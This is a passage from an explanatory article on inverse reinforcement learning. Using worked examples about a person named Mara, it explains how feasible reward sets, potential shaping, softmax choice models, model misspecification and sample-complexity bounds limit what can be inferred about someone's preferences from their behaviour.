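| Preference for office 2 | *r*₂ − *r*₁ | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
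| Loss from one extra month in office 1 | 0.9(*r*₂ − *r*₁) | −1.8 to 1.8 | 0 to 1.8 |
| Loss from never leaving office 1 | 9(*r*₂ − *r*₁) | −18 to 18 | 0 to 18 |

The analyst can add other facts as further inequalities. Suppose Mara says that office 1 is quite pleasant, and the analyst takes this to mean that *r*₁ is at least 0.5. Then *r*₂ must also be at least 0.5, and the preference for office 2 can be at most 0.5.

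This method needs the feasible set to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two feasible rewards is also feasible. Ng and Russell's inequalities guarantee this, but some methods that estimate the set from recorded data add nonlinear penalties for rarely visited states and actions, which make the estimated set nonconvex. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* therefore aims for a convex estimate.

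### A formula for every feasible reward

The inequalities test whether a given reward fits. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, derived a formula that generates all the rewards that fit, including those that depend on the action:

*r*(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s*) − *γ*E[*V*(*s*′)] − *ζ*(*s*, *a*).

Here *s*′ is the next state and E[*V*(*s*′)] is its expected value after taking action *a* in state *s*. *V* can be any number for each state. *ζ* (zeta) is zero for every action the demonstrator uses and can be zero or any positive number for the others.

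The formula comes from rearranging the definition of the advantage, which gives the reward as *V*(*s*) − *γ*E[*V*(*s*′)] plus the advantage. The term *ζ* is the advantage with its sign reversed, or the loss from taking the action once. Under an optimal policy, *ζ* is zero for used actions and at least zero for the others, because no action has a positive advantage. Conversely, for any *V* and any such *ζ*, the demonstrator's policy has the values *V* under the resulting reward and no action has a positive advantage, so the policy is optimal.

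In the kitchen example, a tidy kitchen was worth 20 to Mara and a messy one 17, and leaving the dishes a single time lost her 1.7 points. The formula recovers her reward for leaving the dishes in a tidy kitchen as 20 − 0.9 × 17 − 1.7 = 3. For washing up in a tidy kitchen, *ζ* is zero, so the reward is 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2.

Fixing the values of the states determines the reward for each used action, but puts only an upper bound on the reward for each unused one. With the values at 20 and 17, the reward for leaving the dishes in a tidy kitchen can be at most 4.7, where Mara would be indifferent. It could also be 3, or −1,000. She washes up every evening in all of these cases, so we can't tell from her behaviour how bad the alternative is. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues make the same point about demonstrations in general, which show that an action is optimal but not how suboptimal the others are.

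If the demonstrator uses two actions in the same state, *ζ* is zero for both, however often it uses each one. For example, leaving the dishes nineteen evenings in twenty would imply the same indifference as leaving them one evening in twenty.

The kitchen has four rewards, one for each pair of state and action, and the formula has four free numbers, two values and two losses. Mara's whole policy requires only that the two losses not be negative, so it doesn't determine any of the rewards or any combination of them.

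Allowing rewards to depend on actions also weakens the conclusion about the offices. Suppose Mara gets 1 point for moving from office 1 to office 2, loses 1 for moving back, gets 0.05 for each month she stays in office 1 and nothing for staying in office 2. Moving at once is worth 1 point, while waiting a month and then moving is worth 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95. So she moves at once, even though she prefers staying in office 1 to staying in office 2. We can conclude that she likes office 2 at least as much as office 1 only if we assume that she doesn't care about the moves themselves.

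*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the formula for tasks with a fixed number of steps, in which *V* and *ζ* can differ from step to step. (Its printed formula has a plus sign before the next state's value where there should be a minus.)

### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Three changes to a reward never affect which policy is optimal in a task like Mara's, which goes on indefinitely.

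Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal if the task never ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 point a month raises the value of every policy by 10, so their ranking stays the same. A reward that is constant everywhere therefore makes every policy optimal and belongs to every feasible set. If the task can end, adding a constant may change behaviour. For example, a player who gets an extra point for each move has a reason to prolong the game.

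The second is multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which multiplies every advantage by that number and leaves its sign alone.

*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Choose any number *Φ*(*s*) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward to

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *Φ*(*s*) − *γ*E[*Φ*(*s*′)].

Each step adds the potential of the current state and subtracts the discounted potential of the next one, which the next step adds back. Over a whole sequence everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. That is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. (Adding a constant is a special case, in which all the potentials are equal.)

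Shaping can still make a reward look completely different. Give a tidy kitchen a potential of 10 and a messy one 0:

| State | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Advantage under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | Wash up | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Tidy | Leave dishes | 3 | 13 | −1.7 |
| Messy | Wash up | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| Messy | Leave dishes | 0 | 0 | −1.7 |

Mara washes up every evening under both the original and the shaped rewards, and each lapse lowers her long-run reward by the same amount under both. The shaped rewards could mislead a reader into thinking that she detests washing up in a messy kitchen and loves leaving dirty dishes in a tidy one.

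The first two terms of the formula for feasible rewards, *V*(*s*) − *γ*E[*V*(*s*′)], are potential shaping, with the values as potentials. Every feasible reward is therefore the sum of a shaping term, which depends on the environment's dynamics, and penalties for actions the demonstrator doesn't use.

### When the ambiguity matters

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) developed a way to compare sources of data by the ambiguity about the reward that remains even with unlimited data. They treat each source as a function that takes a reward and returns what the analyst would observe. Two rewards can't be distinguished using a source's data if they produce the same observations. One source is less ambiguous than another if its data distinguish every pair of rewards that the other's do, and at least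 one more pair.

The same test applies to uses of a reward. A use tolerates a source's ambiguity if all rewards that are indistinguishable under that source give the same result in that use.

A reward can depend on the whole transition, meaning the state, the action and the next state. This adds another ambiguity, because a policy depends only on an action's average reward over the states that might follow. An analyst who sees only the policy can't tell how the reward is divided among those states.

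| Source of data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons between complete histories | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for transitions that can never be reached |
| Choices between gambles over complete histories | The same, plus positive scaling |
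| Policy of a noisy demonstrator | Any shaping, and the division of reward among next states |
| Policy of an optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including the size of every loss *ζ* |

Choices with mistakes can be more informative than perfect choices. People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the frequency of mistakes shows how much they care. This inference depends on having the right model of how people make mistakes.

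Some sources of data about a reward function cannot be ranked by how much ambiguity they leave. Choices between gambles determine how the reward is divided among next states but not its scale, while a noisy policy determines its scale but not how it is divided. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

An optimal demonstrator's recorded behaviour leaves the reward more ambiguous than almost any other source considered, so almost all the others are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. The exception is a noiseless ranking of outcomes. If we know only that Mara prefers a corner office to a window desk and a window desk to the basement, we can't tell whether she would choose the window desk or a coin toss between the other two.

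As with Mara's dishwasher, ambiguity that was harmless can become harmful in a new environment, even if the rewards differ only by shaping. Suppose she gets a flatmate who messes up the kitchen overnight half the time, so washing up leaves it tidy the next evening with probability ½. Under her original reward, washing up loses 1 point and gains 0.9 × ½ × 3 = 1.35, so she should carry on. Under the shaped reward, washing up loses 10 points and gains 0.9 × ½ × 13 = 5.85, so a robot that learned this reward would stop. The shaping terms were calculated from the old probabilities of a tidy kitchen, so they no longer cancel under the new ones.

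The problem is worse if rewards can depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function that fits the old policy perfectly can then give an action any average reward in the new environment, wherever that action's effects have changed.

Their test gives only a yes or a no. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that it is often hard to apply, and that a use can fail the test even when the possible results hardly differ. They instead measure the smallest worst-case error the analyst can guarantee. For example, before seeing Mara's policy, the analyst's best guess of her loss from never leaving office 1 was 0, which could have been wrong by 18 points. Her policy shows that the loss is between 0 and 18, so a guess of 9 can be wrong by at most 9. A yes-or-no test would not show that the possible error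 has halved.

### Choosing one reward from the set

Ng and Russell choose one reward with a *maximum-margin* rule. For each state, the rule computes how much higher the expected value of the next state is under the demonstrator's action than under the best alternative. It picks the feasible reward that maximises the sum of these differences minus a penalty, which is *λ* times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. The penalty favours simple rewards that are zero in many states.

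For the two offices, the rule maximises 2(*r*₂ − *r*₁) − *λ*(|*r*₁| + |*r*₂|). If *λ* is below 2, it gives *r*₁ = −1 and *r*₂ = 1, so Mara hates office 1 and loves office 2 as much as the scale allows. If *λ* is above 2, both rewards are zero and she doesn't care where she works. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the analyst's choice of *λ*.

Komanduru and Honorio instead require every gap to be at least 1 and then make the rewards as small as possible. Another option is to average over the whole feasible set.

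| Rule | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | Preference for office 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin, *λ* below 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum margin, *λ* above 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest rewards with gaps of at least 1 | 0 (among other solutions) | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the feasible set | −⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ |

All four rewards fit Mara's policy, but her preference for office 2 ranges across them from the smallest feasible value to the largest. Ng and Russell called their criteria "natural heuristics" for removing degeneracy. Komanduru and Honorio likewise describe the margin and the penalty as choices made to get a unique solution.

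The maximum-margin rule has some merit. If Mara were indifferent between the offices, she could have followed any policy, so her actual policy would be a coincidence, which is a reason to doubt that *r*₁ = *r*₂. Skalse and colleagues rule out the coincidence by assuming that an optimal demonstrator takes every optimal action at least sometimes, so an action she never takes must be strictly worse. But every reward with *r*₂ above *r*₁ predicts the same choices, whether the difference is 0.01 or 2. Seeing those choices can't make one of these rewards more likely relative to another, so an analyst who prefers the larger difference must have some other reason.

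How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate note that if the aim is to imitate the demonstrator, the inferred preferences don't have to be her real ones as long as they help with the imitation. A robot that books Mara's desk would do equally well with any difference above zero. But if a landlord wants to know how much more she would pay for office 2, the answer would depend mostly on the rule.

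Averaging over the rewards requires choosing how to weight them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, examine the common choice of giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1. They find that it favours some policies before the analyst has seen any data, because those policies are optimal for a larger share of the rewards. In the office example, equal weighting gives Mara's policy and its mirror image a 50% chance each. It gives no chance to a policy of always staying put, which is optimal only if the two rewards are exactly equal.

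## What noisy choices reveal, and the cost of a wrong model

If Mara optimises exactly, her lapses show only that she is indifferent between washing up and leaving the dishes, no matter how often she lapses. To infer how much she cares from the frequency of her lapses, we need a model of how often people take each action.

### From frequencies to values

The most common model is the *softmax* rule, under which a person takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*λ*). *Q* is the action's Q-value and *λ* is the noise level. When *λ* is close to zero, she nearly always takes the best action, and when it is very large, she chooses almost at random. If there are two actions, A and B, dividing one probability by the other leaves only the difference between their Q-values:

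log(probability of A / probability of B) = (*Q*(A) − *Q*(B)) / *λ*.

Suppose Mara washes up on 80 of 100 evenings and leaves the dishes on the rest. The odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. If we know that *λ* is 1, washing up is worth about 1.39 points more to her than leaving the dishes. But a hundred evenings are only a sample. The usual 95% interval for her long-run share of washing up is about 72% to 88%, which corresponds to a gap of between 0.95 and 1.98 points.

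This gap is 0.9*c* − *e*, where *c* is the comfort of a tidy kitchen and *e* is the effort of washing up. When Mara always washed up, we could infer only that *e* ≤ 0.9*c*. The frequencies give an equation, 0.9*c* − *e* = 1.39. This rules out the possibility that she cares about neither tidiness nor effort, since she would then wash up half the time. She could still enjoy scrubbing, because *c* = 0, *e* = −1.39 fits exactly as well as *c* = 3, *e* = 1.31.

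If we don't know the noise level, we learn only that 0.9*c* − *e* = 1.39*λ*. The pair *c* = 3, *e* = 1 fits if *λ* is about 1.2, and *c* = 30, *e* = 10 fits if it is about 12. So a careless person with strong preferences can make the same choices as a careful person with weak ones. We can still compare decisions if the noise level is the same in both. If Mara washes up 95% of the time when she expects guests the next day, the gap on those evenings is *λ* log 19, or about 2.94*λ*. Washing up therefore matters a little over twice as much to her before a visit, whatever *λ* is.

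An action she never takes is less informative. The softmax rule gives every action some probability, so a hundred evenings without a lapse would mean only that lapses are rare. We could say with 95% confidence that she washes up at least 97% of the time, which puts the gap at 3.5*λ* or more. We could not put an upper limit on the gap, just as under exact optimisation.

### The part that stays free

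In most decisions the Q-values include future rewards, and we want the rewards themselves. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out which ones fit. In their model, the demonstrator receives a bonus for being unpredictable on top of the ordinary reward. The bonus is *λ* times the *entropy* of her choice, a measure of how evenly she spreads it over the actions. The best policy under this *entropy-regularised* objective follows the softmax rule, and the value of a state, bonus included, is

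*V*(*s*) = *λ* log Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/*λ*),

where the sum runs over the actions. The softmax probability of an action, *π*(*a*|*s*), is then exp((*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*))/*λ*). Taking logarithms gives *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s*) + *λ* log *π*(*a*|*s*). The Q-value is also the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ*E[*V*(*s*′)]. Setting the two equal gives

*r*(*s*, *a*) = *λ* log *π*(*a*|*s*) + *V*(*s*) − *γ*E[*V*(*s*′)].

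When *λ* is 1, the first term is log *π*(*a*|*s*). The formula for an exactly optimal demonstrator had the same two terms in *V*, but it subtracted a loss *ζ*, which could be any positive number, for each unused action. Here −*λ* log *π*(*a*|*s*) replaces *ζ*, and we can calculate it from the action frequencies.

*V* remains free. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of one number per state, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy. The kitchen has four rewards. Mara's policy supplies two numbers, her chance of washing up in a tidy kitchen and in a messy one, so two are left over. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* rewards, the policy supplies *n*(*k* − 1) numbers, and *n* stay free. (Watching the same person in a sufficiently different environment can settle these too, up to a constant.)

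The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had reached the same result in 2002. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) restates the result that two rewards produce the same softmax policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

In Magnac and Thesmar's model, circumstances that the observer can't see, like the visiting friend, raise or lower the reward for each action. The decision-maker makes no mistakes and gets no bonus for unpredictability. If these private influences follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the observer sees softmax choices. Kang proves that this model and the entropy-regularised one lead to the same equations, so an observer can't tell them apart from any record of states and actions.

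Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. Many computer scientists use a third version, *Boltzmann rationality*, which applies the softmax rule to the Q-values of a person who would choose perfectly from then on. This treats the lapses as mistakes. Which account is right matters if a robot takes over the dishes. A robot that washes up every evening improves on Mara if her 20 lapses were mistakes, but if she had good reasons that we couldn't see, it wrongly overrules her on those 20 evenings.

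### Fixing the free part with an anchor

Economists often remove the remaining ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one action, the *anchor action*, in every state. Kang gives Magnac and Thesmar's proof that this determines all the other rewards if the noise level, the discount factor and the effects of each action are known. In John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the analyst supplies its cost. Rawat and Rust describe a more recent study of serialised fiction in which the anchor is giving up on the story, since a reader who quits plausibly gets nothing further from it.

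Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and says it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with a wrong anchor can fit behaviour perfectly and still mispredict it when circumstances change.

The kitchen example supports Rawat and Rust. Suppose *λ* is 1, Mara's true comfort and effort are *c* = 3 and *e* = 1.31, and an analyst sets the reward for leaving the dishes to zero in both states, although it is actually 3 in a tidy kitchen. The formula then gives washing up a reward of 1.39 in both states, so the analyst concludes that Mara likes scrubbing and doesn't care about tidiness. This reward still correctly predicts that she washes up on 80% of evenings.

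The flatmate who messes up the kitchen half the time moves in. Washing up is now worth 0.9 × ½ × 3 − 1.31 = 0.04 points more to Mara than leaving the dishes. She therefore washes up on about 51% of evenings, while the analyst still predicts 80%.

An even simpler choice is to set every *V* to zero, which makes the reward *λ* log *π*(*a*|*s*). Rawat and Rust note that this trivial estimate fits any softmax policy perfectly. Setting *V* to zero amounts to assuming that the demonstrator ignores the future, and Cao and colleagues find that many published methods implicitly rely on the same assumption.

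### How wrong the model can be

So far we have assumed that Mara follows the softmax rule. Skalse and Abate consider an analyst who interprets her behaviour using one model while she follows another, and work out which mismatches are harmless. A mismatch counts as harmless if every reward the analyst might infer is equivalent to her true one. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way.

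| Analyst's model | Harmless departures if we need the optimal policies | Harmless departures if we need the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimisation | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any behaviour that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong noise level |
| Entropy-regularised choice | No simple description | A wrong noise level |

Getting the noise level wrong does no harm because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number. The tolerance for error is greatest when the model is Boltzmann rationality and the reward only has to give the right optimal policies. For example, if Mara washes up more often than not, and washing up is best for her, the exact pattern of her lapses doesn't matter.

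Human weaknesses often break even this condition. Suppose Mara decides every morning to wash up that evening, but usually finds the effort too great when the time comes. The action she takes most often is then not the one she thinks best. Under both softmax models, her behaviour implies that she prefers leaving the dishes, and under exact optimisation it implies that she is indifferent. Psychologists have found much evidence for this kind of impatience, in which people discount the near future steeply and the far future gently. But the standard models all assume a constant discount factor, as Skalse and Abate point out.

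Skalse and Abate prove that even when the discount factor is constant, any error in its value, however small, can lead to a badly wrong reward. They prove the same for errors about how actions affect the next state.

For example, suppose Mara's discount factor is 0.9 but the analyst uses 0.89. Any amount of potential shaping fits her behaviour, so the analyst might infer a reward in which a messy kitchen has a potential of 1,000 and a tidy one 0. The potentials cancel at a discount factor of 0.89, but at 0.9 a hundredth of the next state's potential is left over, which gives a bonus of 10 points for leaving the dishes. This outweighs the 1.39 points in favour of washing up, so a robot using this reward with the correct discount factor would leave the dishes unwashed.

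This is a worst case, and few analysts would accept a reward function with such large values. If rewards had to lie between −10 and 10, the same error could shift the gap by at most about 0.1 points, and the robot would still wash up. Limiting the size of rewards gives less protection when the demonstrator is nearly indifferent, because a shift of 0.1 can then reverse the preference.

Skalse and Abate also show that under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, two demonstrators can have opposite preferences but behave almost identically, because both are nearly indifferent. For example, one might wash up on 50.1% of evenings and the other on 49.9%. A tiny error in the observed frequencies can then lead us to infer the opposite of the true reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which may be rare, and suggest excluding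 them.

The theorems don't establish how often bad inferences happen in practice. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021), who used models of human irrationality from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. This result is more encouraging than the worst case, but it helps only an analyst who can tell which model is better.

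### Learning the model from the same choices

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't infer Mara's preferences and her irrationality together by looking for the simplest combination that explains what she does. Skalse and Abate summarise the paper's theorems as showing that this method always admits degenerate solutions, which fit the behaviour without capturing what the person wants.

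Such solutions are easy to construct for the kitchen. Suppose Mara washes up every evening. She may want a tidy kitchen and choose well, or she may want a messy one and always pick the worst action by her own standards. The second explanation is hardly longer than the first, because it only reverses the sign of every reward and replaces "highest" with "lowest". A third explanation, that she wants nothing and washes up out of habit, is shorter than both. A realistic account would need her actual preferences and a list of human biases, so a rule that favours short descriptions counts against it.

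Most people would dismiss the second explanation at once because they already believe that people tend to act in their own interest, and they didn't get that belief from watching Mara wash up.

The theorems concern a single stream of behaviour with simplicity as the only guide, so one response is to add information from elsewhere. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could treat the reward as known, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could then infer from where the players served how they thought each serve affected their chances of winning. In principle, we could learn how a person errs where the reward is known and apply what we learn where it is unknown, if she errs in the same way in both settings.

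Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in two steps. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah's team concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges. Neither this work nor the tennis study refutes Armstrong and Mindermann, since the tennis study avoids their problem by assuming what the players want. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems show that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations aren't enough to identify what people want, not that preferences are unknowable.

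### Limiting the cost of mistakes

We can also leave the mistakes unexplained and assume only that they lose the demonstrator little reward. Kim and colleagues take this approach in their work on imperfect demonstrators, published in May 2026. For each demonstrator, the analyst sets a limit *ε* on how much reward she can lose compared with an optimal policy. Her feasible set contains every reward function under which her loss is at most *ε*. Setting *ε* to zero assumes that she optimises exactly.

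The constraints are still linear, so linear programming works. The analyst also has to fix the scale of the rewards, because otherwise shrinking all of them would bring any loss within the allowance. Kim and colleagues do this by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1.

With several demonstrators, the analyst keeps only the rewards that fit all of them, so each new demonstrator can shrink the set but not enlarge it. As long as the allowances are large enough, the set still contains every reward the analyst is trying to recover.

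None of the demonstrators has to be good. A wrong reward drops out as soon as one demonstrator's loss under it exceeds her allowance. Kim and colleagues prove that if every badly wrong reward drops out this way, the optimal policy is close to optimal under every reward that remains. They also prove a second guarantee for cases in which a mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal.

The researchers tested the idea on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts to a goal. In one experiment, each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The researchers inferred a reward and measured how far the truly optimal policy's score under that reward fell below the best possible score, so zero is ideal.

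| Experiment | Demonstrators | Feasible-set method | Softmax-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Each knows one portal | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more than the last | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Each knows one more than the last | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |

The softmax-based method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often. When each demonstrator knows only one portal, 19 out of 20 walk past any given portal, so the method learns to walk past it too. The comparison favours the feasible-set method because the softmax rule doesn't describe mistakes made through ignorance, though people often make such mistakes.

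A second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that required five tools, such as addition and division. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. Kim and colleagues checked how often the trained model scored a perfect answer above one with at most one mistake. The feasible-set method did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The softmax-based method averaged 32%, below the 50% that scoring all answers equally would have given.

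Each experiment tests a single reward from the feasible set. Kim and colleagues pick it by assuming that some baseline policy is much worse than the demonstrators and choosing the reward that most separates the two. Good results therefore show that this choice works well, not that every reward in the set would.

The allowances are a bigger difficulty. To bound how many points Mara loses, we would need to know roughly what her choices are worth to her, which is part of what we want to infer. Kim and colleagues list this as a limitation. They suggest starting with generous allowances and tightening them while checking how well the result performs. This is reasonable for training a robot, but it doesn't guarantee any conclusion about the demonstrator, because an allowance that is too tight may exclude her true reward.

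We can compare the assumptions using the 100 evenings on which Mara washed up 80 times. We treat 80% as her exact long-run share, count the comfort of a tidy kitchen as 1 point, and assume that her mistakes lose her at most 0.1 points an evening on average. If washing up is the better choice, she loses 0.9 − *e* points on each of the 20% of evenings when she skips it. Then 0.2 × (0.9 − *e*) is at most 0.1, so *e* is at least 0.4. If washing up is the mistake, she loses *e* − 0.9 points on each of the other 80% of evenings. Then 0.8 × (*e* − 0.9) is at most 0.1, so *e* is at most 1.025.

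| Assumption about Mara | Effort of washing up, *e* |
|---|---|
| Exact optimisation | 0.9 |
| Softmax with a noise level of 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Softmax with an unknown noise level | Anything below 0.9 |
| Average loss of at most 0.1 points an evening | 0.4 to 1.025 |
| Average loss of at most 0.2 points an evening | −0.1 to 1.15 |
| None | Anything |

Every row uses the same evidence, so a stronger behavioural model narrows the set only by assuming more. Two of the models give a single number, but the numbers differ, and watching Mara for another thousand evenings wouldn't change that. With an allowance of 0.1, we can certify that washing up is a chore for her, but with an allowance of 0.2 we can't, because she might slightly enjoy it.

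## More demonstrations and new tasks

Watching Mara wash up more times removes sampling error, but every reward that fits her long-run habits remains possible. To rule out some of these, an observer needs new assumptions or has to see her in a different situation, such as when she is about to move out.

### The distance between two sets

A feasible set estimated from a limited record differs somewhat from the true one. Metelli and colleagues (2023) measure the difference with the *Hausdorff distance*, which is the largest gap between any reward in either set and the closest reward in the other. The gap between two rewards is the largest difference between them for any state, action and step.

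Suppose Mara's preference for office 2 lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and the analyst's estimate runs from 0.4 to 0.9. The distance between the estimate and the true range is 0.1. If the estimate is instead the single value 0.75, it lies inside the true range, but the distance is 0.25 because each end of the range is 0.25 away from it. A method that returns one good reward therefore gives a poor estimate of the whole set.

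### How many samples the set requires

Metelli and colleagues study tasks with a fixed number of steps and let the analyst ask about any situation. A query names a state, an action and a step, and returns a randomly drawn next state and the demonstrator's choice. They prove that for any reliable method there is some task on which it needs, on average, at least on the order of

(*H*³*SA*/*ε*²) × (log(1/*δ*) + *S*)

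queries. *H* is the number of steps, *S* the number of states and *A* the number of actions. *ε* is the largest acceptable distance between the estimated and the true set, and *δ* is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. "On the order of" leaves out a constant factor.

Halving *ε* quadruples the number of queries required. Doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight, or by four if actions have the same effects at every step, because *H*³ then becomes *H*². With ten states, reducing the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1% takes only about a sixth more queries.

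The proof uses a task in which most actions lead to a good or a bad outcome with equal probability, but one action leads to the good outcome slightly more often. The demonstrator doesn't use that action, which rules out any reward that strongly favours the good outcome. The analyst has to find the action to know this. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability ½ + *x* takes about 1/*x*² tosses. The outcome lasts for the rest of the task, so even a bias of about *ε*/*H* matters, and the analyst has to try each action about *H*²/*ε*² times. Multiplying by the number of states, actions and steps gives *H*³*SA*/*ε*². The extra *S* in the brackets comes from a second kind of task, in which an action can lead to many different states and the analyst has to learn all the probabilities.

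Metelli and colleagues also prove that trying every state, action and step equally often comes within logarithmic factors of this bound, so a cleverer choice of queries would not help much in the worst case.

These are mostly queries about the environment, and the main theorem assumes that the analyst already knows the demonstrator's policy. Under exact optimisation the policy is easy to learn, because the analyst only needs to know which actions she ever uses. An analyst who knows how kitchens work would need far less data.

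Convenient restrictions on the reward can make the estimate unstable. Metelli and colleagues give an example in which the analyst requires every unused action to be worse than the demonstrator's by some minimum margin. A tiny error about the environment then leaves the estimated set of rewards empty, although the true set is not. An empty set is normally evidence against the behavioural model, but in this example the model is right and the error about the environment causes the empty set.

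### When the record is fixed

Most analysts can't ask about any situation they like and have only a file of past behaviour. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) works out what they can learn from it. Earlier definitions of the feasible set required the demonstrator's policy to be optimal in every state, including states she never reaches. The paper drops this requirement and asks only that no other policy earns more reward from her starting state. To check even this weaker condition, the analyst has to know where the actions she didn't take would have led.

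Suppose Mara starts with a messy kitchen and washes up every evening, and we don't know what would happen if she left the dishes. Perhaps a cleaner sometimes comes in the morning. Let *q* be the probability that the kitchen would be tidy the next evening anyway. Washing up raises the chance of a tidy kitchen by 1 − *q*, so it is optimal if

*e* ≤ 0.9(1 − *q*)*c*,

where *c* is again the comfort of a tidy kitchen and *e* the effort of washing up. She never leaves the dishes, so *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, however many evenings we watch.

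Lazzati and colleagues respond with two sets. The *sub-feasible set* contains the rewards that fit whatever the unseen effects are. In the kitchen this means that *e* is no greater than 0 and no greater than 0.9*c*. The *super-feasible set* contains the rewards that fit for at least one possibility, so *e* only has to be no greater than one of the two. If in fact there is no cleaner, *q* is 0 and the true feasible set lies between them:

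| Explanation | *c* | *e* | In the subset | In the true set | In the superset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys scrubbing, indifferent to tidiness | 0 | −1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Likes tidiness, finds washing up a chore | 3 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dislikes tidiness, mildly enjoys scrubbing | −1 | −0.5 | No | No | Yes |
| Likes tidiness a little, hates washing up | 1 | 2 | No | No | No |

Lazzati and colleagues prove that these are the tightest subset and superset that anyone can learn from the data. Recording more evenings of the same behaviour doesn't make the two sets equal. They are equal if the data cover every state and action, which is why the method accepts a second dataset recorded under somebody else's policy. For example, we could learn *q* from a few weeks of data on a flatmate who leaves the dishes.

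An analyst who wants to certify claims needs the superset, because it is sure to contain Mara's reward if the behavioural model is right. In the kitchen example, the analyst can still certify that if Mara finds washing up a chore, she likes a tidy kitchen. The subset is useful to an engineer who wants one reward that definitely makes her policy optimal.

With limited data, both estimated sets can be slightly wrong. Lazzati and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that allows for sampling error by enlarging the superset and shrinking the subset. The true set then very probably lies between the two, but this adjustment requires more data.

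Learning Mara's policy takes few demonstrations from her. If she always does the same thing in a given state, one visit reveals her choice there. Suppose the rarest state she reaches appears in 1% of recorded sequences. About 300 sequences then give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This number doesn't depend on *ε*, so greater accuracy requires more data about the environment but not about her.

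### Grades instead of a yes or no

Driving has too many possible states to sample them all. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the feasible set is impractical in problems with this many states, even if the rewards and the effects of actions are weighted sums of a few known features.

Their alternative is to grade each reward by how far the demonstrator's policy falls short of the best possible total under it. Suppose Mara starts in office 1 and moves to office 2 at once. If *r*₁ = 0 and *r*₂ = 1, no policy does better, so the shortfall is 0. If *r*₁ = 0.01 and *r*₂ = 0, she gets 0.01 but could have earned 0.1 by staying, a shortfall of 0.09. If *r*₁ = 1 and *r*₂ = −1, she gets −8 but could have earned 10, a shortfall of 18. The feasible set excludes both of the last two rewards, even though the shortfall is much smaller under the first than under the second.

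Grades are also easier to estimate, because a small error can move a reward across the boundary of the feasible set but changes its shortfall only slightly. With *d* known features, Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of (*H*⁵*d*/*ε*²) × (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) samples of the environment, ignoring logarithmic factors, and this bound no longer includes the number of states.

The grades don't reduce ambiguity, since every reward in the feasible set has a shortfall of 0. Rewards that are close to zero everywhere can also get better grades than they deserve. With *r*₁ = 0.01 and *r*₂ = −0.01, Mara prefers the wrong office, but the shortfall is only 0.18 because the rewards are so small. Accepting every reward with a shortfall below some limit gives the kind of set that Kim and colleagues use for imperfect demonstrators, and choosing the limit is difficult for the same reason.

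### Faster learning of what can be learned

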